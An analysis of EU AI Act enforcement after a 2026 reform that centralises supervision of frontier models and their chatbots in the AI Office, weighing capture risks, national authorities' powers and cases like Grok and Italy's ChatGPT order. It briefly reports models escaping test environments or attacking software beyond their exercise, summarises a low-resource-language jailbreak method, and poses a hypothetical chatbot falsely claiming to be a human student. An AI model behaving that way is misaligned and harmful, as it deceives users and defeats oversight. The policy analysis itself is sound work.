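Combining two queues can also save time. Suppose one team handles only models and another handles only products. Each team receives four cases a year and can finish five, and a case takes a year on average. If the teams merge and everyone can work on everything, the office receives eight cases a year and can finish ten, so the average falls to six months. This is a good argument for a single supervisor if the staff are interchangeable. Someone who can test a model for cyberattack skills may be able to test a chatbot's filters, but a lawyer who handles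 labelling cases cannot replace that tester.

The merged office is also vulnerable when model and product cases arrive together, which is likely because a new frontier model usually comes with a new version of the chatbot. If a model escapes its test environment in the same month, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the AI Office will probably move its best testers to that incident. That would be the right decision, but the product cases would wait, and no national authority could take them over. The Act gives the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request, but sets no deadline for finishing the case.

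The office already has other work. In its first four months of enforcement, it reviewed companies' answers to more than 30 requests for information, while the Commission prepared the procedural rules for product cases and guidelines on the new ban. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). It is too early to tell whether this reflects a backlog, caution or the normal length of a first investigation.

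### Who else can raise the alarm

The AI Act gives a scientific panel a formal role in alerting the AI Office to problems the Office may have missed. The panel had held its first meeting by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must name the provider and give the facts and reasons for the panel's suspicion. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

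The panel's members come from outside the AI Office, so they may well notice problems its staff miss. But to get information from a company, the panel has to ask the Commission to demand it, and the Commission may refuse. If the panel sees only the documents the AI Office has already read, it will tend to miss the same problems. Its alerts also concern models, so a chatbot with badly designed filters on an ordinary model would not normally qualify for one.

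A whistleblower at a model maker may know that a test was rigged or that managers ignored a warning, which neither the AI Office nor a national inspector would learn from the outside. The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts reports about both models and products, and the office has promised confidentiality. The tool's usefulness will depend on whether employees trust that promise enough to risk their careers.

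Outside evaluators have the best record so far of finding problems. AISI found Astra attacking software outside the exercise it had been set, and CAISI found the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent. Both are government bodies outside the EU, and much of their work depends on the companies' cooperation. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office asked about independent external evaluations in its first requests for information, so it evidently wants to use such results.

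All of these people can tell the AI Office about a fault, but none of them can order a company to correct it. If they raise the chance that someone notices a fault to 94%, and the AI Office acts on half of the faults reported to it, it will still act on only 47% of all faults. Landau's pilot had a second way to steer, but the AI Act's backstops for same-provider products mostly provide a second chance to notice a fault.

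Other laws still give authorities some independent powers, because the AI Office's competence is exclusive only for duties under the AI Act. Data protection authorities can still enforce data protection law against a chatbot, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. The legislators confirmed in recitals 15 and 16 that the ban on intimate images does not affect criminal prosecution or victims' remedies under national law.

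The Digital Services Act gives less independence, since the Commission itself enforces it against the largest platforms. It now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for the model. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. This would help each team see what the other has found, but it could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

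### The Grok images

The largest recent test of these backstops began before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which takes the figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users discovered the problem.

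Authorities then acted under several laws.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X over the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation into X over Grok |
| February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Opened an inquiry into X over the images |
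| 8 September | Ireland's media regulator | Irish Online Safety Code | Opened an investigation into X's age checks |
| 2 December | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services |
| 2 December | AI Office and national authorities | AI Act | Could begin enforcing the new ban |

The September case concerned X's age checks, not the images. Molloy (2026), in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, explains that the Irish regulator's own supervisors had become concerned that the checks might not work. The Brussels Times reported that the December questions went to companies through which people find or download such apps. Questioning these companies can reach many small apps at once without a separate case against each maker.

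Ofcom's investigation provides the best evidence for having a second regulator look. While gathering evidence about Grok, Ofcom discovered that accounts whose users had not been confirmed as adults could still see some of the pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and X changed its service in response. Ofcom would probably not have found this fault if it had left the Grok case to others. The Irish regulator also had concerns about age checks at X, but it is unclear whether it reached them independently.

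SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, stopped UK-based users of the standalone chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). When a company can set its filters by country, as it could here, one strict authority does not automatically raise the standard for users elsewhere.

Having several authorities did not lead to a quick decision either. By mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional view on whether X had broken the law. The Commission's investigation still seemed to be open in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has, and this case gives some support to better enforcement.

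If the same images appeared today, only the AI Office could enforce the AI Act against Grok's provider, because Grok is part of a very large platform. The Irish data protection authority could still open its inquiry, and prosecutors could still investigate. The Commission would enforce both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so its political or practical reluctance could delay both cases.

Fewer other safeguards would apply if the only supervisor missed a model's dangerous cyber abilities. The Grok images were public, their victims could complain, and several existing laws applied to them. A chatbot's ability to break into company networks may leave no trace until someone uses it, and data protection law gives no authority a general power to order stronger cyber filters. The EU has also shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier for victims to sue AI companies.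 The New Indian Express reported that some members of the European Parliament argue the AI Act does not cover research and testing at all. The Commission replied that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. If the members of parliament are right, having more AI Act supervisors would not help, because none of them could act before a model's release.

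## Whether one supervisor is easier to capture

A supervisor can miss a fault because its testers looked in the wrong place, but it can also find the fault and let it pass because acting would upset people it depends on. Economists call it regulatory capture when this becomes a habit and the regulator drifts towards serving the firms it supervises, or other special interests. This can happen without bribery, since an official who has worked with a company's safety team for two years may come to see its problems the way the company does.

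The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. Firms have more reason to organise than the public does, because an industry's rules matter a great deal to each firm in it, while the harm from lax rules is spread thinly across millions of people. Aubert and Laffont's *Multiregulation in developing countries* (2000) explains that American companies often asked for a regulator, partly to protect themselves from extortion by local politicians.

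Critics of the 2026 reform fear that model makers now have only one body to win over. How much this matters depends on how model makers try to win it over.

### Four ways to win over a supervisor

Lobbying is the most visible way to capture a supervisor. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers much more than AI, and it depends on companies making honest declarations in the EU's transparency register. The European Commission wrote that its staff had held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 while preparing its simplification proposals, which shows that stakeholders had access but not that they influenced the proposals.

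Joint supervision changes lobbying less than the critics suggest, because the Commission already supervised the models and wrote the guidelines for the whole Union. The difference is that a company can now raise a case about its chatbot with the same office it meets about its model. Campaigners also benefit, because a small privacy group that cannot follow 27 authorities can follow one.

Companies can also use their knowledge of their models as leverage over a supervisor. The AI Office can compel a model maker to answer questions and give access, but not to volunteer help. A cooperative company may brief testers before a release or point out a weakness that they would have needed weeks to find. If the same office then considers fining the company over its chatbot, its staff may worry about losing that help. The threat of a large fine over a product may also give the company a reason to cooperate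 over the model. Both effects are inferred from incentives. The best-documented delay in access, to Anthropic's Mythos model, came from US export controls.

The prospect of a future job can also influence officials, though more slowly. Most of the posts the Commission planned for the reform are temporary, so many of the staff will need another employer within a few years. Model makers are obvious candidates, and someone who knows both how the AI Office tests models and how it builds product cases is worth more to them than someone who knows only one. EU staff rules require former officials to declare any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. An official who hopes for a job with a model maker may still be strict, because finding serious faults is a good way for a tester to build a reputation. Agarwal and his colleagues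 found no sign that the hope of a job made American bank examiners lenient.

Political pressure usually comes from governments. A government that wants to protect a product now has to persuade one institution, when before it might have had to persuade several. That institution can resist pressure better than most national authorities, but it has more to lose because it negotiates trade for the whole Union.

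### The argument for dividing a regulator

The formal case for dividing supervision comes from economists who model capture as a private bargain. A regulator learns something damaging about a company, and the company offers a favour in return for silence. The state can prevent the bargain by making honest reporting at least as attractive to the regulator as the favour, which is easier when the favour is smaller.

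In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort showed that splitting tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can make capture harder, even if all of them are self-interested. Each regulator sees only part of the company's situation and does not know what the others have found, so it does not know exactly how much its silence is worth to the company.

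Suppose an inspector finds a dangerous ability in a model, and the company would pay up to €10 million for the inspector's silence if its chatbot is otherwise sound, but only €6 million if the chatbot has another fault that will soon force it off the market. Both cases are equally likely. An inspector who has examined the model and the chatbot knows which case applies and can demand the full amount, which averages €8 million. An inspector who has examined only the model has to guess. Demanding €10 million would work half the time and bring in €5 million on average, so this inspector does better to demand €6 million, which the company will always pay. The state then has to outweigh a bribe of €6 million instead of one that averages €8 million.

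The result depends on inspectors making the safe demand, which the company accepts whatever its situation. Laffont and Martimort found that, under this condition, the result still holds if the company's preferences or the order of events change. The result also depends on the regulators keeping their findings from each other. That secrecy is awkward for AI because joint supervision is meant to let model testers and product inspectors pool their knowledge. Stopping them from sharing it would make a private bargain harder, but they would also be more likely to miss combined faults like those in ChatGPT Agent.

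Another version of the argument does not need the wall. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) modeled a company whose carelessness can cause a serious accident. They studied whether the same body should inspect the company before an accident and investigate it afterward. Both jobs involve checking whether the company took care.

If one body both inspects a company and investigates it afterwards, the company can promise that body the same payment whatever happens. If a different body investigates, the company and the first inspector risk exposure. A payment does them no good when the later investigation succeeds, so they have to make larger payments in the remaining cases. Larger payments are harder to hide and to pass on, which makes the bargain less attractive.

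Suppose the company would pay up to €10 million on average for the inspector's silence, and a payment of €*x* million is worth only €(*x* − 0.02*x*²) million to the inspector because of the trouble of hiding it. The figures are again invented, but the formula has the same form as one in Hiriart and colleagues' examples.

| Chance that a separate investigator uncovers the truth | Payment in the remaining cases | Average value to the first inspector |
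|---|---|---|
| None, because one body does both jobs | €10 million | €8 million |
| 4% | €10.4 million | €7.9 million |
| 20% | €12.5 million | €7.5 million |
| 50% | €20 million | €6 million |

The 4% row matters for frontier AI. If a careless company has a 5% chance of causing an accident, and a later investigation uncovers the carelessness 80% of the time, the chance of exposure is 4%, so a separate body that waits for a catastrophe would hardly reduce the temptation. A second supervisor that can test products before anything goes wrong would reduce it much more, and national authorities could have provided that kind of check under the 2024 text.

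In the model, a combined body also gains nothing from an inquiry after an accident, because the careless company has already lost the reward that the inquiry could have taken away. A separate investigator is still useful, because the prospect of its inquiry disrupts the earlier bargain.

Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated accidents. Concern about the department's independence from the industry led the government to create a separate investigation board. Hiriart and colleagues use this case to illustrate their model, but they don't test whether flying became safer. They criticise the US Department of Energy for making the opposite change, moving nuclear safety enforcement from two offices into one.

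### What division costs

Dividing the two jobs in the accident model would bring no benefit if large favours were no harder to hide than small ones. The company can also try to win over both supervisors. The state then has to keep both honest, and separation is worthwhile only if the first inspection is likely enough to succeed. Setting up another body also costs money, and Hiriart and colleagues expect more investigations and possibly larger budgets.

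Several supervisors can also ask too much of a company. Corrupt officials who each set their own bribe may together take more than a single official would, and even honest officials may each add a demand that seems reasonable by itself until the total is excessive. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that two regulators leave a company with less of the profit it makes from its private information, but also produce a less efficient outcome. In AI, this could lead companies to withhold useful products that a single supervisor would have allowed.

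The EU also pays its officials differently from the state in these models, which rewards inspectors for reporting carelessness. The AI Office's fines go into the general EU budget, and nobody at the office earns more by finding a fault. A second supervisor would therefore help by reducing the number of successful bargains between companies and officials, not by saving money on rewards. The economists also assume a fairly precise exchange of silence for money, but officials who slowly adopt a company's outlook may not notice that they have conceded anything.

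### A small authority and a large employer

The opposite argument is that a small authority is easier to capture. If a company employs thousands of people in a country and pays a large share of its corporate tax, the national regulator faces the local consequences of a harsh decision. A central body can spread those consequences across the Union and afford better lawyers.

American history gives this some support. According to Aubert and Laffont, cities were often the first to regulate utilities, and states took over when the cities appeared corrupt, extorted money from companies, or could not deal with firms that operated in several places. But companies also learned to influence higher levels of government. In 1913 the telephone company AT&T promised to connect its rivals' networks to its own. In 1921, after heavy lobbying, Congress exempted AT&T's takeovers of other telephone companies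 from competition law, which made much of that promise ineffective.

Countries have also responded to corruption in opposite ways. After corruption scandals on its railways in the nineteenth century, France increased central control, because most people trusted the central state to act in the public interest. The United States responded to similar scandals by limiting what politicians could decide. The French approach works if the central state is more honest, which is the point in dispute.

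People in Brussels usually treat Ireland as the test case. Google, Meta, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters there, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the large privacy cases against them. Critics have accused it for years of being slow and lenient. The strongest evidence for this comes from cases in which other countries' authorities objected to its draft decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, can issue binding decisions in such disputes.

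| Case and year of final decision | Irish draft | Result after the Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information, 2021 | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | Fine of €225 million |
| Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising, 2023 | Accepted the basis Meta relied on | Rejected it; fines of €390 million |
| Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States, 2023 | Order to stop the transfers, no fine | Same order, with a fine of €1.2 billion |

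The table shows that the Irish regulator was more lenient than other authorities, but not that it was captured, since it may have held a narrower view of the law or feared losing in court. Its later record also gives some reason to doubt the accusation. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft decision. It also opened its own inquiry into X over the Grok images.

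The suspicion of capture persists. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the country's three data protection commissioners, and privacy campaigners protested. Her appointment is evidence that people move between a company and its regulator, but not of how she decides cases.

People who favour a single AI supervisor cite Ireland as proof that national authorities are too close to their largest employers. The dispute supports this claim, but other authorities corrected the Irish regulator because they could see its draft decision and force a change. When the Board also told the regulator to investigate Meta more widely, the regulator sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. Under the AI Act, no group of national authorities can force the AI Office to change a draft decision or investigate further. The reform therefore removes both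 the danger of a captured host country and the kind of check that corrected the Irish regulator.

That danger was already smaller under the AI Act, because a company would have had to win over every active national authority, not just the one in its host country.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and the AI Act defines references to the office as references to the Commission. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. It has no matching rule for the AI Office and relies instead on the EU treaties, which forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The treaties protect the Commission from outside pressure but do not shield its supervision of AI from its other tasks.

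Some of those tasks conflict. In its reform proposal, the European Commission promised to strengthen competitiveness and to help Europe pursue "an AI-first approach safely". It listed central oversight alongside measures to reduce the burden on companies. The AI Office has units for safety and compliance and others for innovation and uptake, all under the same director. Delaying a popular product could therefore count as a success for one unit and a setback for another.

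The British Post Office had a stronger version of this conflict in the nineteenth century, when it licensed private telephone companies while running the telegraph as a state monopoly. Aubert and Laffont report that it kept the long-distance telephone lines for itself to protect its investment in the telegraph. The Commission has no chatbot of its own to protect, so its conflict is milder and more political. It wants Europeans to use AI and European firms to succeed.

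In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the model maker Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in important parts of the AI Act. The reform later delayed the requirements for sensitive uses by 16 months, but the request need not have caused the delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards and missing national authorities as the reasons, and both problems were real.

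Trade is the harder conflict, since most frontier model makers are American. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Any large fine under the AI Act would become part of this dispute.

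The Commission nevertheless fined several large platforms in 2025. In April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, a few days after the press reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held up the decision. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

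These cases make it hard to claim that American pressure has stopped the Commission from acting, but it is less clear whether pressure has made it more lenient. The fines on Apple and Meta were well under 1% of their worldwide turnover, although the law allows 10%. That could reflect caution about trade, or how recently the rules had begun to apply. Caution about trade could also explain the slow pace of the Grok investigation, but Ofcom, which does not conduct trade policy, has been slow too.

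Because the EU sets tariffs and negotiates trade as a bloc, retaliation for a national decision would often hit all 27 countries. A national authority might therefore take a tough decision without giving much weight to the damage elsewhere, whereas the Commission has to consider the damage to every member state. People may disagree about whether this caution is responsible or weak, but either way it could help a company escape an order. Moving the AI Office from the Commission into an independent agency would reduce the influence of trade concerns on its decisions, but would not necessarily make it harder to lobby.

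### Judging a product after accepting its model

A joint supervisor may hesitate to act against a product when doing so would call its own review of the model into question, a danger that has little to do with outside pressure. Suppose the AI Office examines a model's safety case (the maker's structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable) and raises no objection. A year later, one of its product inspectors finds that the filters on a chatbot built on that model are easy to bypass. If the office acts, journalists will ask why it was satisfied with the model.

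In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. In March 2019, the aircraft had its second fatal crash within five months. China grounded it on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA said it had been waiting for data linking the two crashes, which may well be true. But regulators that had relied largely on the FAA's approval found it easier to act than the FAA, which had granted it, and the United States could not stop them.

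The danger is smaller for AI in one respect, because the AI Office does not license models before their release. It will often have accepted a safety case only by not objecting, which is easier to reverse than a certificate. A finding about the product also need not contradict the earlier judgement. If the office accepted a model because its filters worked, evidence that they have stopped working is a good reason to revise that judgement.

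Some of the office's decisions will be harder for it to reverse. Under European Union law, if the office closes a product case by making a company's commitments binding, it can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The office's own misjudgment of the evidence is not a listed ground. A newly discovered way around a filter might count as a change in the facts, but a company would probably dispute this.

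Certificates will add to the problem from December 2027, but only for the few high-risk products that need an outside check before sale. The testing bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the maker pays them directly. If the AI Office later finds a certified product unsafe, it will contradict a test done in the Commission's name. The office can at least blame the testing body, and the Commission can take the work away from that body.

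A separate product supervisor could still show some of this reluctance, because a small national authority might assume that a model is safe if the AI Office has raised no concern. But it would have no earlier decision of its own to defend. The AI Office could achieve some of the same effect by giving product cases to staff who had no part in assessing the model, though the reform does not require this.

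### Who could notice a captured supervisor

The available safeguards work best against overly harsh decisions, because the company has a strong incentive to challenge those in court, but hardly anyone is likely to challenge a lenient one.

The duty to publish decisions on breaches and commitments gives some protection against capture. It also appears to cover decisions to close an investigation because the office found no breach, which fall under the same article of the law. Outsiders could then compare how the office treated different companies. The duty does not cover cases the office never opened. If the office declines a national authority's request to act, it sends its reasons to that country's contact office but does not have to publish them, so capture would be easiest to hide in these refusals.

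The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requiring any change. These talks can fix a fault faster than a formal case, but they also give the company a private opportunity to persuade the office not to impose a stricter remedy. In ordinary EU competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of proposed commitments and let others comment before accepting them, but the new AI Act articles contain no such requirement.

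That omission matters because, as Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988) argues, a hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change the proposals of a regulator that may have come to identify with the industry. The AI Act lets anyone complain about a product, and the Commission consults the public on its guidelines, but only the company has a right to respond to the findings in its own case. A group that suspects a settlement is weak will usually learn the terms only after they are binding.

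The European Parliament can question commissioners, hold hearings and set up a committee of inquiry. It cannot overturn a decision about a product or dismiss the head of the AI Office. Its strongest power is a vote to remove the entire Commission, which would be out of proportion to one lenient settlement. Members also have their own interests. Some want stricter enforcement, while others want fewer rules for companies in their countries.

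Outside experts and auditors could be a more practical check because the AI Office must share the information they obtain with the relevant national authorities, which makes a serious finding harder to hide. But the office decides whether to appoint anyone and whom to choose, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Experts who depend on the office for future work also have some reason not to embarrass it.

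## What national authorities can see and do

A national government that thinks the AI Office has been too lenient with a company can no longer bring its own AI Act case against that company over a product built on the company's own model. Its officials can still take complaints, try the product as ordinary users, use other laws and ask the AI Office to act. How much protection this gives depends on whether what they learn reaches someone who can act on it, and whether they will keep looking for faults when someone else decides what to do about them.

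### What people notice locally

National authorities may notice mistakes that a central supervisor might miss. Latvians elect their parliament on a Saturday, so a Latvian would notice at once if a chatbot told voters to go to the polls on Sunday, but a tester in Brussels might not. National inspectors may also learn of problems that a product's maker may not know about. A school inspector may hear from teachers that a homework assistant marks correct grammar as wrong, and a labour inspector may learn that managers let a chatbot decide who works the night shift.

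National officials get much of this information easily, through people they already deal with. Consumer bodies hear from customers, equality bodies from people who believe they have suffered discrimination, and data protection authorities from people who want to know what data a company holds about them. The AI Office can hire translators, but someone must first decide which conversations are worth translating.

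Local knowledge can help show where a model's safeguards are weak, though it adds little to testing whether a model can break into a company network. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, and to fewer than 1% in English. That model is long out of date, and companies now test in more languages, but Anthropic's test of harmful requests to Fable 5.1 covered only seven, while the European Union has 24 official languages.

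### A complaint from Riga

Suppose a model maker's chatbot offers a "study friend" for teenagers. In English it says it is a machine, but in Latvian it tells a 13-year-old girl in Riga it is a student called Anna. Her mother finds the conversation and complains. She may well have a case under the AI Act's transparency rules.

| Stage | Time limit | How the complaint can stall |
|---|---|---|
| The mother saves the conversation | None | The app deletes it, or she does not know that a rule exists |
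| She looks for the right authority | None | The app does not show whose model it runs on |
| The Latvian authority checks the complaint | None in Article 75 | The chatbot behaves properly on the day of the test |
| The authority asks the AI Office to act | None | It has more urgent work, or too little evidence |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | Four months | It declines |
| The AI Office investigates | None | The company has replaced the version that caused the problem |
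| The AI Office orders a correction | A reasonable period, which the office sets | The correction works in English but not in Latvian |

The mother could skip two of these stages by writing to the AI Office herself. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which for this product is the AI Office, and she may write in Latvian. But Article 85 does not set the authority a deadline or give her a right to a decision. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it can do that by filing hers with others until a pattern appears.

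A request from the Latvian authority carries more weight. Under Article 75(2a), a national authority can ask the European Union's AI Office to assess a case if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules and explain the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers, giving reasons if it will not.

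Gathering the reasons for the request is difficult. The Latvian authority can open an account and talk to "Anna", but it cannot use the AI Act to demand the maker's logs or test results. If the chatbot behaves well when the authority tests it, the only evidence for the request may be one family's screenshots.

A sentence in Article 75a(2) of the amended Act also lets an authority that only "has reason to suspect" a breach request the same assessment from the AI Office, but it sets no deadline. The office could therefore argue that the four-month limit does not apply to requests it considers poorly supported.

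All formal requests under Article 75(2a) go through a single point of contact in each country. A country that has not yet named its authorities may have nobody to make the request.

If the AI Office opens a case, it must keep the Latvian contact point informed of major developments, but it has no similar duty to the mother. The company might argue in its defence that a label at the top of the screen says "AI". The mother may be the person best able to explain why a 13-year-old believed Anna instead of the label, but Article 75 gives her no right to comment on the company's defence.

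### Who hears what, and when

The Latvian authority would learn less about the investigation than the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The AI Office must send the authority in that country copies of its requests for information and tell it about an inspection in advance. For many American companies that country is Ireland, so officials in Dublin may know about a case months before officials in Riga.

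From December 2027, reports of serious incidents with high-risk products will follow the same route under Article 75(1a). If a model maker's recruitment tool rejects qualified women in Porto, the report will go to Brussels and perhaps on to Dublin. The article does not mention the country where the harm occurred.

Another rule may partly close this gap. When an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, Article 73 requires the authority that receives the report to inform the national bodies that protect those rights, and this duty now applies to the AI Office. A Portuguese equality body could therefore learn of the case even if the Portuguese market surveillance authority does not. The Act does not specify which country's bodies the office must inform, but leaving out those in the victims' country would make little sense.

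The AI Office has to notify an affected country's authority only late in a case. Under Article 75(1d), it must do so before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a product on that country's market. The notice lets officials warn schools or hospitals that depend on the product, but not block the decision. If a case ends without any of these measures, the office does not have to notify the authority.

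The AI Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate". The draft that governments discussed in February 2026 said only that it "may" do so. The change gives national officials a better argument for being consulted, though the office still decides when consultation is appropriate.

### When a case is urgent or the office refuses

The AI Office has the legal means to act quickly. It may use its general market surveillance powers before it opens an investigation, including the power to order a company to correct a fault. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before such an order, but in urgent cases the general law on market surveillance allows an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards. The company could object that the new articles require preliminary findings before any finding of a breach. The office would have a reasonable answer,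 because recital 33 says it may rely on this general power.

A national authority has no equivalent power against the maker of a same-provider product, even in urgent cases. It can mark its request as urgent and telephone the office. The law requires the office to answer "without undue delay", and within four months at most.

If the AI Office refuses a request, the authority can send a new one with better evidence or raise the matter at the AI Board. The mother can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force the AI Office to open a case. None of these options lets another authority enforce the AI Act in place of the AI Office.

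National authorities may still be able to act under other laws. The AI Act does not change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and recital 36 confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights keep any power they have to demand information directly from companies. Latvia's data protection authority could therefore ask the chatbot's maker what it does with the girl's conversations. Under the GDPR, authorities can also ban a use of personal data and fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

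The mother also has firmer rights under the GDPR. She can complain to the authority in her own country and go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or tell her about its progress within three months. But if the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority normally leads the case. The Latvian authority can take urgent measures in Latvia for up to three months, but it needs to show why it could not wait.

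Consumer law fits the story of Anna better. A chatbot that poses as a student may mislead consumers, and EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid misleading them in ways that affect their decisions as customers. National consumer authorities can order interim measures and, as a last resort against serious harm, obtain restrictions on access to a website. A company based elsewhere in the EU may argue that its home authority should handle the case, which can cause delays.

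These authorities will find it hard to use evidence from the AI Office, because Article 75a(8) reserves what the Office learns in product investigations for AI Act purposes. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents kept under the Act, and its new wording no longer limits this to high-risk products. Data protection authorities and equality bodies clearly qualify, but a consumer authority probably does not, even though it may have the best legal case against "Anna".

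### Italy acts alone

A national authority can use privacy law to restrict a chatbot, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a software fault exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI did not properly inform people whose data it collected, had no evident legal basis for using the data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected to false statements about people in the chatbot's answers.

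OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In April the Italian authority listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form that let people in Europe object to their data being used for training, and a question about users' age. The episode took about four weeks, whereas Article 75(2a) allows the AI Office four months to decide whether to start.

No other EU country blocked ChatGPT. Spain opened an inquiry, France examined complaints, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate the national authorities. People elsewhere still benefited, because OpenAI offered the objection form outside Italy too. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the April 2023 changes are better evidence of what the authority achieved.

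The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes both a chatbot and the models behind it, went differently. On 28 January 2025 the Italian authority asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could apparently keep using it.

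Several other European authorities questioned DeepSeek or warned the public. Berlin's data protection commissioner came closest to following Italy by reporting the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content because of its data transfers to China. That month, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings. The consumer case thus led to a change in the product, while the privacy order had led to no visible change.

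Both privacy orders were quick because the Italian authority could decide alone. In 2023 OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, so no other country's authority had to lead the case. OpenAI has since set one up in Ireland, so Italy would now need the urgent procedure to act alone again. A company with no EU office still answers to every data protection authority in the EU.

The Italian cases support the claim that a second authority can find faults and get them corrected, but they provide much less evidence about dangerous capabilities. Italy obtained better information, a way to object and a question about users' age, none of which would have stopped a capable model from helping an attacker.

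### What governments and data protection bodies wanted

National governments foresaw many of these gaps. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in February 2026, the Netherlands warned that "a regulatory gap may emerge" if the AI Office declined a case, because national authorities could not step in even if they suspected a breach. It expected the problem to grow as smaller organisations learned to build general-purpose models and their products came under the AI Office's supervision too.

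| Government | What it asked for | What the final law does |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | A right for national authorities to raise concerns without waiting for the office to ask | Grants it, through requests for action |
| Portugal | A clear role for the country where an incident happens | Sends the information to the provider's home country |
| Poland | National involvement when the office needs access to public-sector systems | Requires the national authority to assist |
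| Spain | Access to the findings of the office's outside auditors | Grants it to the relevant authorities |
| Netherlands | A continuing national role for products used in public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections | Exempts justice and, with a doubtful cross-reference, police and border bodies; leaves benefits and elections with the AI Office |
| Austria | National control over the banned practices | Leaves them with the AI Office for products in its remit |
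| Estonia | A limit to cases with cross-border aspects | Sets no such limit |
| Sweden | A right to refuse burdensome requests for help | Requires consent for lending staff, but contains no general right to refuse |

The Dutch row matters for local scrutiny. If a model maker sells a tool meant to influence how people vote, the AI Office supervises the maker, even though local officials know the parties, candidates and voting rules. They can examine how a campaign uses the tool, but must ask the AI Office about the tool itself.

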